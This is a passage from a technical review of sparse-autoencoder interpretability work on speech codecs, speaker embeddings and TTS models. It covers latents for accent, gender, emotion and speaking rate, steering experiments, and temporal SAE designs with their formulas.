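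*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper on text models, reports that dense latents span the same subspace in SAEs trained from different random starts, although the individual latents change. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found the same pattern among rare latents when they trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. They counted a latent as recurring if another run had a latent whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. Merged latents could easily fail this test, because the boundaries between voice groups are arbitrary. In the example with a phone of strength 4 and a voice of strength 3, the same phone merged with two voices at right angles gives a cosine of 16/25, or 0.64. A latent that changes between runs is therefore not necessarily noise. Comparing the subspaces as well as the individual latents would show whether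 the voice information recurs.

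## Tests on speaker traits in codecs and speech generators

No study seems to have measured how long a latent for a speaker's voice stays active. In several studies, researchers have looked for latents that carry accent, gender, age or emotion, and in some they have changed those latents to see whether the speech changes too. These experiments come closest to testing what an SAE does with an always-present attribute. Their evidence about timing depends on whether the SAE received whole recordings or single frames, and on which frames the researchers changed.

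### Accent in averaged codec vectors

In a March 2026 study, Wang and colleagues looked for accent in four codecs: EnCodec, Mimi, DAC and SpeechTokenizer. They averaged the frame vectors of each recording and trained TopK SAEs on the averages. They then trained two classifiers to distinguish North American from British speakers, one on the SAE latents and one on the averages, and compared their F1 scores. They repeated this for 16 combinations of dictionary size and sparsity budget.

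The latents kept nearly all the accent information when the budget was at least a quarter of the vector's size, but at 5 per cent the codecs differed. Wang and colleagues trained two more classifiers on reduced versions of the code to see how the latents carried accent. One received only the identities of the active latents, and the other received only their strengths, sorted from largest to smallest. The table gives the change in F1, in percentage points, for dictionaries ten times the size of the vector.

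| Codec | Active latents | F1 on averages | Full code | Identities only | Strengths only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec, 6 kbit/s | 7 | 80.2% | −20.4 | −38.9 | −25.6 |
| DAC | 52 | 79.7% | −3.4 | −9.9 | −4.8 |
| Mimi | 26 | 88.8% | −7.7 | −8.6 | −24.7 |
| SpeechTokenizer | 52 | 92.4% | −5.8 | −6.8 | −23.6 |

Mimi and SpeechTokenizer were trained partly to imitate speech encoders, so their codes have a more phonetic structure. Wang and colleagues conclude that Mimi and SpeechTokenizer represent accent mainly by which latents are active, while EnCodec and DAC represent it mainly by how strongly the latents are active.

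This only loosely resembles the distinction between voice types and dense coding. Dense coding describes a voice by the strength of each latent, but the sorted list does not record which strength belongs to which latent. It keeps only the overall profile of the code, such as whether a few latents dominate. Oddly, this profile alone gives an F1 of 75 per cent for DAC. Recording conditions might explain this, because the data combine 11 collections. If British and American speakers come largely from different collections, a classifier could partly be detecting differences in microphones or recording levels.

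The EnCodec result is also weaker than it looks. Americans make up 69.9 per cent of the test recordings, so a classifier that always answers "American" has an F1 of 82.3 per cent for Americans and zero for the British, an average of 41.1 per cent. Given only the identities of the active latents, the EnCodec classifier reached 41.3 per cent, so it learned practically nothing. With a dictionary half as large, it reached 61 per cent. EnCodec's vectors have only 128 entries, which leaves seven active latents compared with DAC's 52, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may affect the comparison.

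More of EnCodec's accent information survived at a lower bitrate. The full code lost 7 to 10 points at 1.5 kilobits per second and 16 to 20 at 6 kilobits per second, although the averages were equally informative at both rates. Wang and colleagues suggest that accent is easier to decompose at the lower rate because it uses two codebooks instead of eight.

Like the SAEs that Mariotte and colleagues trained on averages, these tests cannot show whether an accent shifts every frame slightly or shifts a few vowels a lot.

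### Sparse autoencoders on speaker embeddings

Speaker embeddings are another kind of whole-recording vector. In *Sparse Autoencoder Insights on Voice Embeddings*, Pluth, Zhou and Gurbani (2025) used TitaNet to reduce 4 to 8 seconds of a phone call to a vector of 192 numbers. They trained TopK SAEs on 1.1 million of these vectors from about 29,000 speakers.

In a dictionary of 200 latents, of which 20 were active at a time, one latent identified recordings of Spanish speech with 99.2 per cent precision and 95.5 per cent recall. Another identified hold music almost as well. When the dictionary was enlarged to 300 latents, the Spanish latent split into one for Spanish-speaking men and one for Spanish-speaking women. Each new latent merges language and gender, which are both constant within a recording.

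None of the dictionaries had a latent for English, the language of most of the training data. Pluth and his co-authors suggest that English is the default and that the Spanish latent marks a departure from it. This would be expected if the bias represents the most common type of recording. The researchers left gender out of their search because even human annotators found it harder to label than expected. They also could not tell how the latents represent properties that vary continuously, such as pitch and speaking rate.

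Wu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *LISE*, argue that SAEs are unsuitable for speaker embeddings because most voices lie somewhere between "dark" and "bright", with no sharp boundary. They instead describe each voice by 35 nearly orthogonal components with non-negative weights, and they do not limit how many are active. Rebuilding the embeddings from these components raised the speaker verification error rate only from 2.3 to 3.1 per cent for one embedding network and from 1.8 to 2.1 per cent for another.

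Wu and colleagues also tested whether people can hear what a component represents. Listeners heard three speakers with the highest weights on it and three with the lowest, then assigned other speakers to one of the two groups. They were right 83.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.1 per cent for principal components and 49.0 per cent for a sparse code of zeros and ones. Listeners described one component as a deep, resonant voice and another as a slow-paced female voice.

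These results support the idea behind dense coding, that a few graded directions can describe most voices. They do not show that an SAE would do worse, because Wu and colleagues did not train one, and the binary code discards the strengths that an SAE keeps. The listening test also used only speakers from the two ends of a ranking of 5,994, so it does not show how listeners would hear speakers with weights in between.

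### Steering single frames in five codecs

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues switched from analyzing averages to analyzing single frames. They added the speech tokenizer of Qwen3-TTS to the four codecs and trained one SAE per codec, with a dictionary ten times the size of the frame vector. They looked for latents associated with gender, age or accent, changed them and decoded the result into sound. They used separate classifiers to check whether the voice had changed in the intended direction.

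For each latent *i*, they counted the frames on which it was active in an average recording of each group, *A* and *B*. They ranked the latents by

$$s_i = \frac{r_i^{A} - r_i^{B}}{r_i^{A} + r_i^{B} + 100\,\tau},$$

where *r* is the count and τ is the median of *r*ᴬ + *r*ᴮ over the latents that are ever active. They selected the 30 latents with the highest scores for group *A* and the 30 with the lowest for group *B*.

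The term 100τ strongly favours latents that are active often. Suppose τ is 10 frames. A latent that is active on 4 frames in women's recordings and none in men's has a score of 4/1,004, or 0.004. One that is active on 100 frames for women and 80 for men has a score of 20/1,180, or 0.017, so it ranks higher even though it distinguishes the groups far less clearly. A difference of 100 to 80 could also arise because one group's recordings are 25 per cent longer, since the counts are not divided by length.

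To steer from one group to the other, Wang and colleagues set the target group's latents to α and the source group's latents to −α, but only in frames where those latents were already active. With *A*ₜ as the set of latents active in frame *t*, the change to the frame is

$$\Delta_t = \sum_{i \in S_{\text{target}} \cap A_t} (\alpha - z_{t,i})\, w_i \;-\; \sum_{i \in S_{\text{source}} \cap A_t} (\alpha + z_{t,i})\, w_i .$$

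Unlike an offset, this change varies from frame to frame, and it is zero wherever none of the 60 selected latents is active. The mean density of these dictionaries is 1 per cent. If each selected latent were active independently on 1 per cent of frames, 55 per cent of frames would stay unchanged. At a density of 5 per cent, only 5 per cent would. The study does not report the share of frames changed, which is an essential figure for a trait that should be present throughout.

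The restriction also prevents this method from activating a latent that is inactive for a whole recording. If the SAE had one latent for male voices, active throughout men's recordings and never in women's, steering from female to male could not use it. Steering in that direction can succeed only by removing the source latents or changing target latents that women's speech also activates.

Steering had the clearest effect on gender. When women's recordings were steered towards male, the predicted probability of a female voice fell sharply in all five codecs even at α = 0, which only deletes the selected latents where they are active. At α = 20 it was close to zero. Steering in the other direction brought the probability close to 1 in Mimi, SpeechTokenizer and the Qwen tokenizer, but had less effect in EnCodec and DAC. This asymmetry could arise because steering cannot switch on silent latents,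 though Wang and colleagues did not test that.

Wang and colleagues changed the apparent gender by deleting a few dozen latents, while Aparin and colleagues had to remove roughly 2,000 to erase accent. These counts are not directly comparable, because the studies used different criteria as well as different traits. Wang and colleagues needed only to change an existing classifier's output, whereas Aparin and colleagues had to make a classifier fail even when it was retrained after each deletion.

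Age was harder to control. Steering made older speakers sound younger in all five codecs, but it made young adults sound older in only some. The largest effect was in SpeechTokenizer, where the predicted age of young adults reached 52. In EnCodec, steering never raised it above that of the unsteered reconstruction. Encoding and decoding without steering had already raised it from 27.8 to 36.7 years, which shows how easily the age classifier responds to changes in sound quality.

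Steering between American and British accents worked in both directions, but a larger α did not always strengthen the effect. For DAC and EnCodec, steering towards an American accent had its greatest effect at α = 0. Steering American speech towards a South Asian accent had only a modest effect.

As a control, Wang and colleagues steered randomly chosen latents in Mimi. Gender predictions stayed close to those for the unsteered reconstruction, and age and accent predictions moved less than with the selected latents. This suggests that the selection matters, but frequently active latents tend to rank higher, so the random set probably changed much less of the recording. Thirty latents with an average density of 1 per cent produce 0.3 changes per frame, compared with three at 10 per cent. Random latents of matching density would be a better control.

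Steering generally raised the word error rate and lowered predicted sound quality. Wang and colleagues infer that the selected latents do not fully isolate the trait. Merging would cause this damage, because deleting a latent for "[a] in a female voice" also removes part of the [a]. Pushing latents to values such as −20, which ordinary codes do not contain, would also cause it. At α = 0, Mimi and the Qwen tokenizer showed similar shifts in gender, but Mimi's speech remained more intelligible.

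A study without SAEs found a similar difference between gender and age. In *Probing Neural Audio Codecs with Speaker Traits and Speech Characteristics*, Lee, Feng and colleagues (2026) decoded speech from only the first few codebooks of 17 codecs and checked how many codebooks classifiers needed to give the same answers as for the original recording. Sex needed the fewest on average, age and voice quality needed many more, and accent and emotion fell in between. Lee and colleagues hypothesise that sex may depend little on time scale because pitch or spectral shape is enough to recognise it.

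They also compared versions of the same codec with different frame rates. Earlier codebooks preserved more information about most traits at the higher rate. This could be partly because doubling the frame rate also doubles the number of codes each codebook supplies per second, so the result does not isolate the effect of finer timing.

### Conflicting reports on EnCodec and Whisper

Aparin and colleagues also tried EnCodec but left it out of their paper because the resulting latent space was "not sufficiently sparse", though they give no figures. Paek and colleagues, by contrast, present EnCodec as one of three successful cases, along with the codec WavTokenizer and the continuous vectors of DiffRhythm.

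The two reports probably differ more in their standard of sparsity than in their findings. Paek and colleagues measured sparsity as the share of latents that are inactive, which was 55 to 95 per cent for EnCodec. Their sparsest EnCodec dictionary has 16,384 latents, so if 95 per cent are inactive, about 820 are still active in each frame to describe a vector of 128 numbers. Aparin and colleagues allowed 50 active latents for vectors of 768 numbers, a standard by which an SAE with 820 active latents would hardly count as sparse.

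WavTokenizer was much sparser, with 99.3 to 99.9 per cent of latents inactive. It uses a single codebook, so every frame is one entry from a list. EnCodec's quantised frames are also sparse in a trivial sense, because its codebooks form a dictionary that rebuilds each frame exactly with at most 32 active directions. But the later codebooks only correct the errors left by earlier ones, and nothing ensures that their entries are meaningful.

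Paek and colleagues used linear classifiers to identify pitch, loudness and brightness of tone from single frames of their latents. Accuracy for pitch, in 66 steps, was 75 to 87 per cent across the three models, regardless of sparsity. For loudness, in 20 steps, it was 56 to 63 per cent with EnCodec and 17 to 49 per cent with the other two. Accuracy was lowest for brightness, at 17 to 46 per cent. Adding a classifier's weights to the latents changed the corresponding property of a recording and left the others largely intact.

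Paek and colleagues used the same classifiers to track DiffRhythm as it turned noise into music over 32 refinement steps. Pitch settled first, at about step 21, then brightness, while loudness was still changing at the end. The steps are stages of computation rather than moments in the music, and the analysis averages over all frames. All three properties can change from note to note, so the analysis doesn't test a constant attribute.

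Reports on gender in Whisper also conflict. An informal experiment trained an SAE on the last encoder layer of Whisper-tiny and tried to predict the speaker's gender from the few latents that differed most between male and female voices. The classifier identified almost none of the women. But Aparin and colleagues identified gender in Whisper-small and HuBERT from only a small set of latents.

Whisper-tiny may still encode this information despite the failure. The dictionary had 1,152 latents, three times the number of entries in the activation, and about 52 per cent of them were active, so each frame was spread over some 600 latents. A handful of these could easily miss a property distributed over many. The experiment also did not test a classifier on the activations themselves, which would have shown whether the information was missing from the layer or lost in the SAE.

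### Laughter, speaking rate and gender in CosyVoice 3

Speech generators allow a different test, because researchers can change a latent while the model is generating its output. Koriagin and colleagues trained SAEs on several layers of the language model in CosyVoice 3, using about 250 million tokens. In layer 20, which they studied most closely, 74 per cent of latents had most of their strongest activations at speech tokens, and only 4 per cent had them divided between text and speech.

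Gemini wrote the labels from each latent's strongest examples. To check a label, the researchers gave Gemini weaker examples of the same latent mixed with examples of other latents, and asked it to rate how well each one matched the label. The score is the probability that an example of the latent is rated higher than an example of another latent, so guessing gives 0.5. Labels for text latents scored 0.921 and labels for speech latents scored 0.653. Labels for latents active on both scored 0.558, although a few of these latents were clear, such as one for stutters and hesitations in both transcript and sound.

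The speech latents may still have a clear meaning despite their low score. The one-second clips are long enough for a [k], whose label scored 1.0, but they give little evidence of speaking rate. The same model wrote and checked the labels, so a consistent error could raise the scores.

Koriagin and colleagues steered three latents with very different natural time scales. They generated speech from 40 voices and 10 texts and judged the results with automatic measurements.

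| Property | Usual time scale | Measurement | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laughter | A brief event | Probability of laughter | 0.015 | 0.791 |
| Speaking rate | A stretch of speech | Voiced duration | 3.96 s | 10.57 s or 2.75 s |
| Gender | The whole recording | Probability of a male voice | 0.629 | 0.944 or 0.063 |

In all three interventions, the researchers encoded the activation at every speech token, including the tokens of the voice sample that the model imitates. They then added a fixed amount to one latent and decoded the result. The amount was 50 to 60 times the latent's usual scale, and it was negative for slower speech and for a male voice.

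Steering with the same vector at every step thus produced a brief event, a change of tempo and a different voice. The laughter probability indicates that the output contained laughter, but not when it occurred or how long it lasted. Koriagin and colleagues did not report whether the laughter was continuous or occasional. The speaking-rate result shows that a constant vector can control a property that exists only across a sequence of steps. Presumably, the model detects something like "slow" in each activation and generates more tokens for each sound.

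A separate test measured how well one latent could distinguish laughter, emotions or accents from neutral speech. At layer 20, the best single latents scored 0.695 for laughter, 0.887 for emotion and 0.789 for accent, on the same scale as the labels. Classifiers using the full activations scored 1.000 for all three from layer 12 onwards. Each test used only the last token of a recording. A voice is as present there as elsewhere, but a laugh may have ended, which could explain the low score for laughter.

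The perfect scores are also suspect because the laughter, emotional speech, accents and neutral speech each came from a different collection. A classifier could have separated them by always-present attributes of the recording, such as the microphone or the room, without detecting the traits under study.

### Emotion and random latents

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) controlled their material more tightly. They used the speech generator IndexTTS2, which takes the voice from one recording and the emotional style from another, to generate every combination of 400 sentences, 20 voices and seven emotions. They then trained an SAE with 4,096 latents and a budget of 32 on the results.

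The search for anger latents compared angry and neutral versions of the same sentence in the same voice. A latent's score was the share of angry utterances in which it was active at least once, minus the same share for neutral ones. The six best latents all scored 1, meaning each was active in every angry utterance and in no neutral one. This is the clearest separation in any of these studies, but the score does not reflect how long a latent stays active. Sentences and voices varied independently of emotion, but the recordings that supplied the emotional style did not, so a latent might track some other property of those recordings.

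Du and colleagues then added a fixed amount to the six latents at every token. They compared this with a single vector, the difference between average emotional and average neutral activations, and with six latents chosen at random.

| Method | Similarity to anger | Similarity to happiness | Similarity to sadness | Listeners' rating of emotion (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six selected latents | 0.912 | 0.885 | 0.880 | 3.22 |
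| Difference of averages | 0.910 | 0.879 | 0.876 | 3.10 |
| Six random latents | 0.892 | 0.813 | 0.858 | 1.82 |

Random latents scored almost as well as the selected ones for anger on the automatic measure, but the 20 listeners rated them far lower. Du and colleagues also tried selecting latents by how many tokens they were active on, which should favour emotions that last. This gave a similarity to anger of 0.825, worse than random selection. An automatic emotion score alone is therefore weak evidence that a particular latent matters. The same caution applies to the codec studies, which used only automatic measures.

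The difference of averages needs no SAE and did nearly as well with listeners as the selected latents. Under strong steering, the selected latents gave a lower word error rate, 0.57 per cent against 2.86 per cent for the difference of averages. A larger dictionary of 10,240 latents reconstructed the activations better but split the emotions across more latents, as happened with the Spanish latent in TitaNet's embeddings.

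### Why steering does not identify a dedicated latent

Du and colleagues point out that their intervention is approximately a constant shift of the activation, like the steering of Whisper and MusicGen. The result depends only on the latent's direction, not on when the latent naturally activates.

A merged latent can therefore steer a constant trait. In the earlier example, the phone [a] with a strength of 4 and a voice with a strength of 3 share one latent. Its direction, scaled to length 1, has a component of 0.8 along the phone and 0.6 along the voice. Adding 10 units of this direction to every frame moves each frame 6 units towards the voice, even if the latent is normally active only during [a]. It also moves each frame 8 units towards [a], which could cause word errors.

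Steering several merged latents together hides the fact that each one also encodes a phone. Suppose six latents encode the same voice and six different phones, each with a voice component of 0.6 and a phone component of 0.8, and all phone directions are at right angles. The voice components add up to 6 × 0.6 = 3.6, but the phone components combine to only √6 × 0.8 ≈ 1.96, so the sum has a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the pure voice direction. Steering all six would therefore look much like steering a single voice latent, even though each is active during only one phone.

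In CosyVoice 3, setting the gender latent to strongly negative values made voices more male, although the SAE itself never produces values below zero. This likewise shows that the model uses the latent's direction for gender on both sides of its starting point, but it does not show that the latent is active throughout women's speech and inactive in men's.

Steering also works without any dictionary. Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering*, sped up and slowed down recordings artificially and took the difference between the average activations as a direction for speaking rate. They compared two ways of using it. One adds a fixed amount at every step. The other, clamping, measures the activation's current position along the direction and moves it to a chosen value:

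$$h \leftarrow h + k\Delta\,\hat v \qquad \text{or} \qquad h \leftarrow h + \bigl(k\Delta - \langle h - c,\, \hat v\rangle\bigr)\,\hat v .$$

Here *v̂* is the direction, *c* the average for normal speed, Δ a unit of speed and *k* the requested number of units.

With the fixed shift at *k* = −2, Qwen3-TTS failed to finish 92 per cent of its utterances. Clamping slowed its speech from 3.54 to 2.14 words per second, with a word error rate of 8.6 per cent, up from 6.6 per cent without steering. When steered towards faster speech, the model kept accelerating over a long sentence under the fixed shift, but settled at a steady rate within a few words under clamping. These models build each step on their own earlier output, so adding the same vector in every frame can have an effect that grows over time.

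Verdini and colleagues could also predict speaking rate from nearly every layer, but could change it only by steering layers near the middle. So steering a latent may have no effect on a trait even if the latent predicts it well. A latent that does change the trait when steered may rarely be active.

Comparing the two interventions on the same latents would help test when those latents are active. Wang and colleagues change a latent only where it is already active, and Koriagin and colleagues change it everywhere. If a gender latent is active throughout a recording, both interventions should have nearly the same effect. If it is active only during certain phones, the restricted change should be much weaker and should leave the voice in the other frames mostly as it was.

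## Sparse autoencoders that take time into account

A per-frame SAE can lose continuity that the activations have. Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) measured this loss on video in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained a TopK SAE on DINOv2, an image model that they applied to each video frame. At the same position in the picture, the average correlation between consecutive frames was 0.435 for the original activations but only 0.277 for the latents. For example, a latent for a hand pushing an object might be active in frame 3, inactive in frame 4 and active again in frame 6. Dokme and Vishwanath attribute the loss to the TopK rule, because a tiny change in an activation can alter which latents are among the *k* strongest.

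*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect such switching. If an SAE can use at most k latents per activation, and the activations near a point vary in k or more dimensions, then the SAE must use different latents for some neighbouring activations to reconstruct them accurately.

Four designs try to build time into the decomposition. Nearly all published tests use language models, though Dokme and Vishwanath extended one design to video. On audio, researchers seem to have tried only the simplest version of one design, which averages each recording before training. For the rest, one has to infer from the formulas how they would behave on audio frames.

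### Temporal SAEs

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, reserve 20 per cent of the dictionary for properties that last. The reserved latents must reconstruct each activation as well as they can on their own, and the whole dictionary must reconstruct it too. A further loss term rewards the reserved latents for agreeing on neighbouring tokens. Let *u*ₜ be the strengths of the reserved latents at token *t*, *s* the cosine similarity, and *N* the number of neighbouring pairs in a batch. The term is

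$$L_{\text{agree}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp s\bigl(u_t^{(i)},\,u_{t-1}^{(i)}\bigr)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp s\bigl(u_t^{(i)},\,u_{t-1}^{(j)}\bigr)}$$

plus the same expression with the two tokens exchanged. The numerator rewards similarity between a token and the one before it. The denominator penalises similarity to tokens from other pairs, which mostly come from other texts. Without it, the reserved latents could satisfy the loss by never changing.

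On Gemma 2 2B, this SAE explained 75 per cent of the variance, against 76 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. Its latents were better for identifying an exam question's subject and the question a token came from, and about as good for identifying parts of speech. Bhalla and colleagues also measured the largest jump in each latent's strength between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation. The average was 0.10 for the reserved latents and 0.15 for the others.

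The reserved latents are not always smoother than the rest. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, trained their own copies and got the same two values on Gemma. But on the smaller language model Pythia-160M, their reserved latents jumped more than the rest (0.18 against 0.11), whereas Bhalla and colleagues had reported the opposite (0.09 against 0.17).

The design assumes that lasting properties are the ones that neighbouring steps share. This is reasonable for text, where the next token is usually a different word. But at 50 Hz, audio frames are 20 milliseconds apart. If every phone lasted 80 milliseconds, three quarters of neighbouring pairs would fall within a single phone, so a latent for [s] could be in the reserved group and still satisfy the agreement term most of the time. Neighbouring frames also cover overlapping stretches of sound, especially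 in Whisper.

The model's own processing can make neighbouring tokens even more alike. *Do We Need Distinct Representations for Every Speech Token?* (2026) tracks the similarity of nearby tokens through the layers of large speech language models. This similarity generally rises, falls and rises again with depth, and in deep layers the tokens within one word have highly similar vectors.

### Setting the comparison distance in milliseconds

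The strictness of the agreement term depends on the time between the two frames it compares. If events of length *d* follow one another without gaps, two frames a time Δ apart belong to the same event with probability 1 − Δ/*d*, or zero if Δ is longer than *d*.

| Event | 20 ms apart | 200 ms apart | 1 s apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, 80 ms | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Syllable, 200 ms | 90% | 0% | 0% |
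| Note, 500 ms | 96% | 60% | 0% |
| Intonation unit, 1.67 s | 99% | 88% | 40% |
| Voice of a single speaker | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Comparing frames 20 milliseconds apart hardly separates a phone from a voice. After 200 milliseconds phones have ended, although the same sound may recur, and after one second notes have ended too. At 3 or 4 text tokens per second of English speech, neighbouring tokens are 250 to 333 milliseconds apart, or 12 to 17 frames at 50 Hz. Replacing "the previous token" with "the previous frame" in the text recipe would therefore impose a much weaker constraint.

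Bhalla and colleagues varied the distance between compared tokens in text. When they compared each token with one chosen at random from about the previous 25, a classifier's score for the source text rose by 0.11 and its score for parts of speech fell by 0.10. A longer distance thus captures more of what the whole passage has in common and less local detail. In speech, 25 tokens take six to eight seconds, or 300 to 400 frames.

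The choice of frames in the denominator matters as much. Bhalla and colleagues mostly contrast a token with tokens from other texts. In audio, anything that distinguishes one recording from another would help to lower that loss, including the voice, the microphone and the room. The reserved latents might therefore describe recordings without separating these three. *SiamCTC* (2026), which trains a speech encoder rather than an SAE, also rewards similarity between adjacent frames, but it takes the contrasting frames from the same sequence, at least a set number of steps away. A voice equally present in all of these frames cannot help to distinguish them. For an SAE, this choice should favour notes and phrases over voices.

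The video results suggest that any gains for audio would be modest. On DINOv2, the temporal loss raised the frame-to-frame correlation of the latents from 0.277 to 0.299 and the accuracy of an action classifier from 19.1 to 20.2 per cent, but the explained variance fell from 45 to 32 per cent. Another setting raised the correlation to 0.462, higher than in the original activations, but explained 28 per cent of the variance. On VideoMAE, which was trained on video rather than still images, the loss barely changed classification accuracy. Speech encoders are also trained on sequences, so they may gain as little.

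Smoothing the latents of a trained SAE is not a substitute for an SAE that takes time into account. In the same tests on DINOv2, a running average of the latents barely changed the correlation (0.280) and reduced classification accuracy to 7.1 per cent.

### Temporal Feature Analysis

Lubana and colleagues split each activation into a part that the context explains and a part that is new. Both parts use the same dictionary *D*:

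$$x_t \approx D\,(p_t + n_t), \qquad n_t = \sigma\bigl(D^{\top}(x_t - D\,p_t)\bigr).$$

An attention layer computes *p*ₜ as a combination of earlier activations, weighted by their relevance to the current one. The new part *n*ₜ is an ordinary sparse code for whatever is left. Only *n*ₜ has a sparsity limit, so a lasting property can stay in *p*ₜ without counting toward that limit at every step.

The researchers tested the split on Gemma 2 2B by separating its activations into slowly and rapidly changing components of equal energy. They then scored the similarity between these components and each code from 0 to 1.

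| Code | Similarity to slow component | Similarity to fast component |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

In short stories, the predictable codes of two tokens were also much more similar when the tokens belonged to the same event. On web text, the method explained 79 per cent of the variance, the same as a BatchTopK SAE.

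Luo and colleagues got worse results with their version of this design, which explained 62 per cent of the variance on Gemma, compared with 73 per cent for both a BatchTopK SAE and their own method. They trained their version on half as many tokens, which may matter because its attention layer has about a billion parameters. They also counted nearly 3,700 nonzero entries per token in the combined code. If a voice ended up in the predictable part, it would be separate from the phones but no easier to name than before.

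The method assumes that the new part is independent from one time step to the next, which fits audio frames badly. In an 80-millisecond phone at 50 Hz, the last three frames are largely predictable from the first. The ten-second recording discussed earlier has 100 phones in 400 frames of speech, so the new part would be concentrated in roughly 100 frames at the starts of phones, and the predictable part would mix the voice with the current phone. Preventing the attention layer from using the last 300 milliseconds should move phones back into the new part. Even then, because the layer uses the current frame to select what to retrieve, an [s] could count as predictable if the speaker had produced another [s] two seconds earlier.

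The first frame of a recording has no frames before it, so everything in it is new, including the voice and the room.

### Persistent SAEs

Luo and colleagues let training decide how long each latent should last. Their encoder produces a sparse activation *a*ⱼ,ₜ for latent *j*, as usual, but the decoder reads a running state *h*ⱼ,ₜ:

$$h_{j,t} = \gamma_j\,h_{j,t-1} + (1-\gamma_j)\,a_{j,t}, \qquad \hat{x}_t = W_{\text{dec}}\,h_t + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

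Each latent has its own learned decay γⱼ between 0 and 0.999. When γⱼ is near 0, the state follows the current activation, and when it is near 1, the state averages over a long stretch of past activations. The sparsity budget limits the activations but not the state, so with a budget of 20, the state had about 500 nonzero entries, most of them small remnants of earlier activations. Reconstruction from the 20 largest entries was almost as good as from the full state.

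On Gemma 2 2B the method explained 73 per cent of the variance, the same as an ordinary SAE. Luo and colleagues then joined exam questions from different subjects and trained classifiers to identify the current subject. Classifiers using the slowest 1 per cent of latents scored 0.80, where guessing gives 0.5. Those using a random 1 per cent of an ordinary SAE's latents scored 0.52, and those using the whole persistent dictionary scored 0.83. Adding learned decays to an SAE after training gave a score of only about 0.55 for the slowest 1 per cent, so the latents and their decays have to be learned together.

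Most of the learned decays were short. On Pythia-160M the median was about 0.13, and 95 per cent of latents were below about 0.45. Among the slow latents that Luo and colleagues list for Gemma, the highest decay is 0.918, for a latent about cosmology.

With a decay of γ per step, a latent's state falls to 37 per cent of its value −1/ln γ steps after the latent stops being active. Converting this time to seconds requires the frame rate.

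| Quantity | 12.5 Hz | 25 Hz | 50 Hz | 75 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.8 | 360 ms | 180 ms | 90 ms | 60 ms |
| γ = 0.98 | 4 s | 2 s | 1 s | 0.7 s |
| γ = 0.999 | 80 s | 40 s | 20 s | 13 s |
| Training window of 256 steps | 20.5 s | 10.2 s | 5.1 s | 3.4 s |

The cosmology latent's decay of 0.918 corresponds to about 12 tokens, or three to four seconds of speech. At 50 Hz, the same span would need a decay of 0.993 to 0.995. An audio version should therefore learn much larger decay values than the text version if it is to represent anything longer than single sounds.

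The running state smears a phone's activation over later frames. Suppose a latent with γ = 0.8 has an activation of 1 throughout a phone of four frames. Its state rises to 0.2, 0.36, 0.49 and 0.59, then decays. Only 41 per cent of the state's total strength falls within the phone, and the rest comes afterwards. For a note of 25 frames, the share within the note is 84 per cent. Latents for phones would need a decay close to zero, which training can produce.

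A voice has the opposite problem, because it is present from the first frame but Luo and colleagues set the state to zero at the start of every sequence. With a constant activation of 1, the state after *t* frames is 1 − γᵗ. For γ = 0.999, this is only 0.23 at the end of a 256-frame training window and 0.39 after ten seconds at 50 Hz. Stronger activations would not solve this, because the state would still rise while the voice stays the same. Even with the best constant multiplier, the state would leave 23 per cent of the voice's squared length unexplained over the window. Training would probably settle on a shorter decay for the voice.

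Dividing the state by 1 − γᵗ would give a constant input its full value from the first frame. Luo and colleagues do not use this correction. It would not help with conversations, where another person may start speaking mid-sequence. Ten seconds after the new voice starts, a latent for the old voice with γ = 0.999 would still have 61 per cent of its state.

Despite these problems, the design could greatly reduce how much of the sparsity budget a voice uses. If a latent with γ = 0.98 is active on every tenth frame, with a strength of 10, its state stays between 0.91 and 1.09. Over ten seconds, it counts toward the budget 50 times instead of 500. Something in the sound would have to determine which frames activate the latent, since the voice is much the same in all of them. In text, slow latents tended to activate at punctuation and conjunctions. In speech, they may activate at pauses, since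 Feng and her co-authors found speaker information in HuBERT's silent frames.

Training on sequences also reduces variety within a batch. A step of about 2,048 tokens consists of eight sequences of 256, so an audio version would include at most eight recordings per step. The 2,500 frames in each of Aparin and colleagues' shuffled batches could come from hundreds of recordings.

### Averages over spans and chunks

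The remaining design averages the activations over a stretch of time before the SAE encodes them. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, average over one turn in a conversation between a person and a chatbot. For a turn *T*,

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} x_t, \qquad L = \lVert \bar{x} - \hat{x}(\bar{x}) \rVert_2^2 .$$

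One set of active latents then describes the whole turn, however long it is. When a chatbot wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, the most active latents included one for incorrect answers to digit puzzles. The most active latents of a per-token SAE concerned digits and arithmetic and did not reflect the mistake. The researchers picked this example to illustrate the contrast, but a language model judge also preferred the turn-level descriptions overall.

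Applying an existing per-frame SAE to averages is not equivalent to training an SAE on them. The squared reconstruction error for turn averages, relative to their squared length, was 0.097 for an SAE trained on averages and 0.355 for one trained on single tokens. An average is unlike any single activation in the per-token SAE's training data.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, use shorter spans of 32 to 512 tokens and vary what the SAE has to predict. Let μ_A and μ_B be the averages of two neighbouring chunks of one document, and *f* the SAE's encoder and decoder together. Mean-Chunk reconstructs its own input, while Cross-Chunk predicts the neighbour:

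$$L_{\text{mean}} = \lVert f(\mu_A) - \mu_A \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{cross}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\lVert f(\mu_A) - \mu_B \rVert^2 + \lVert f(\mu_B) - \mu_A \rVert^2\bigr).$$

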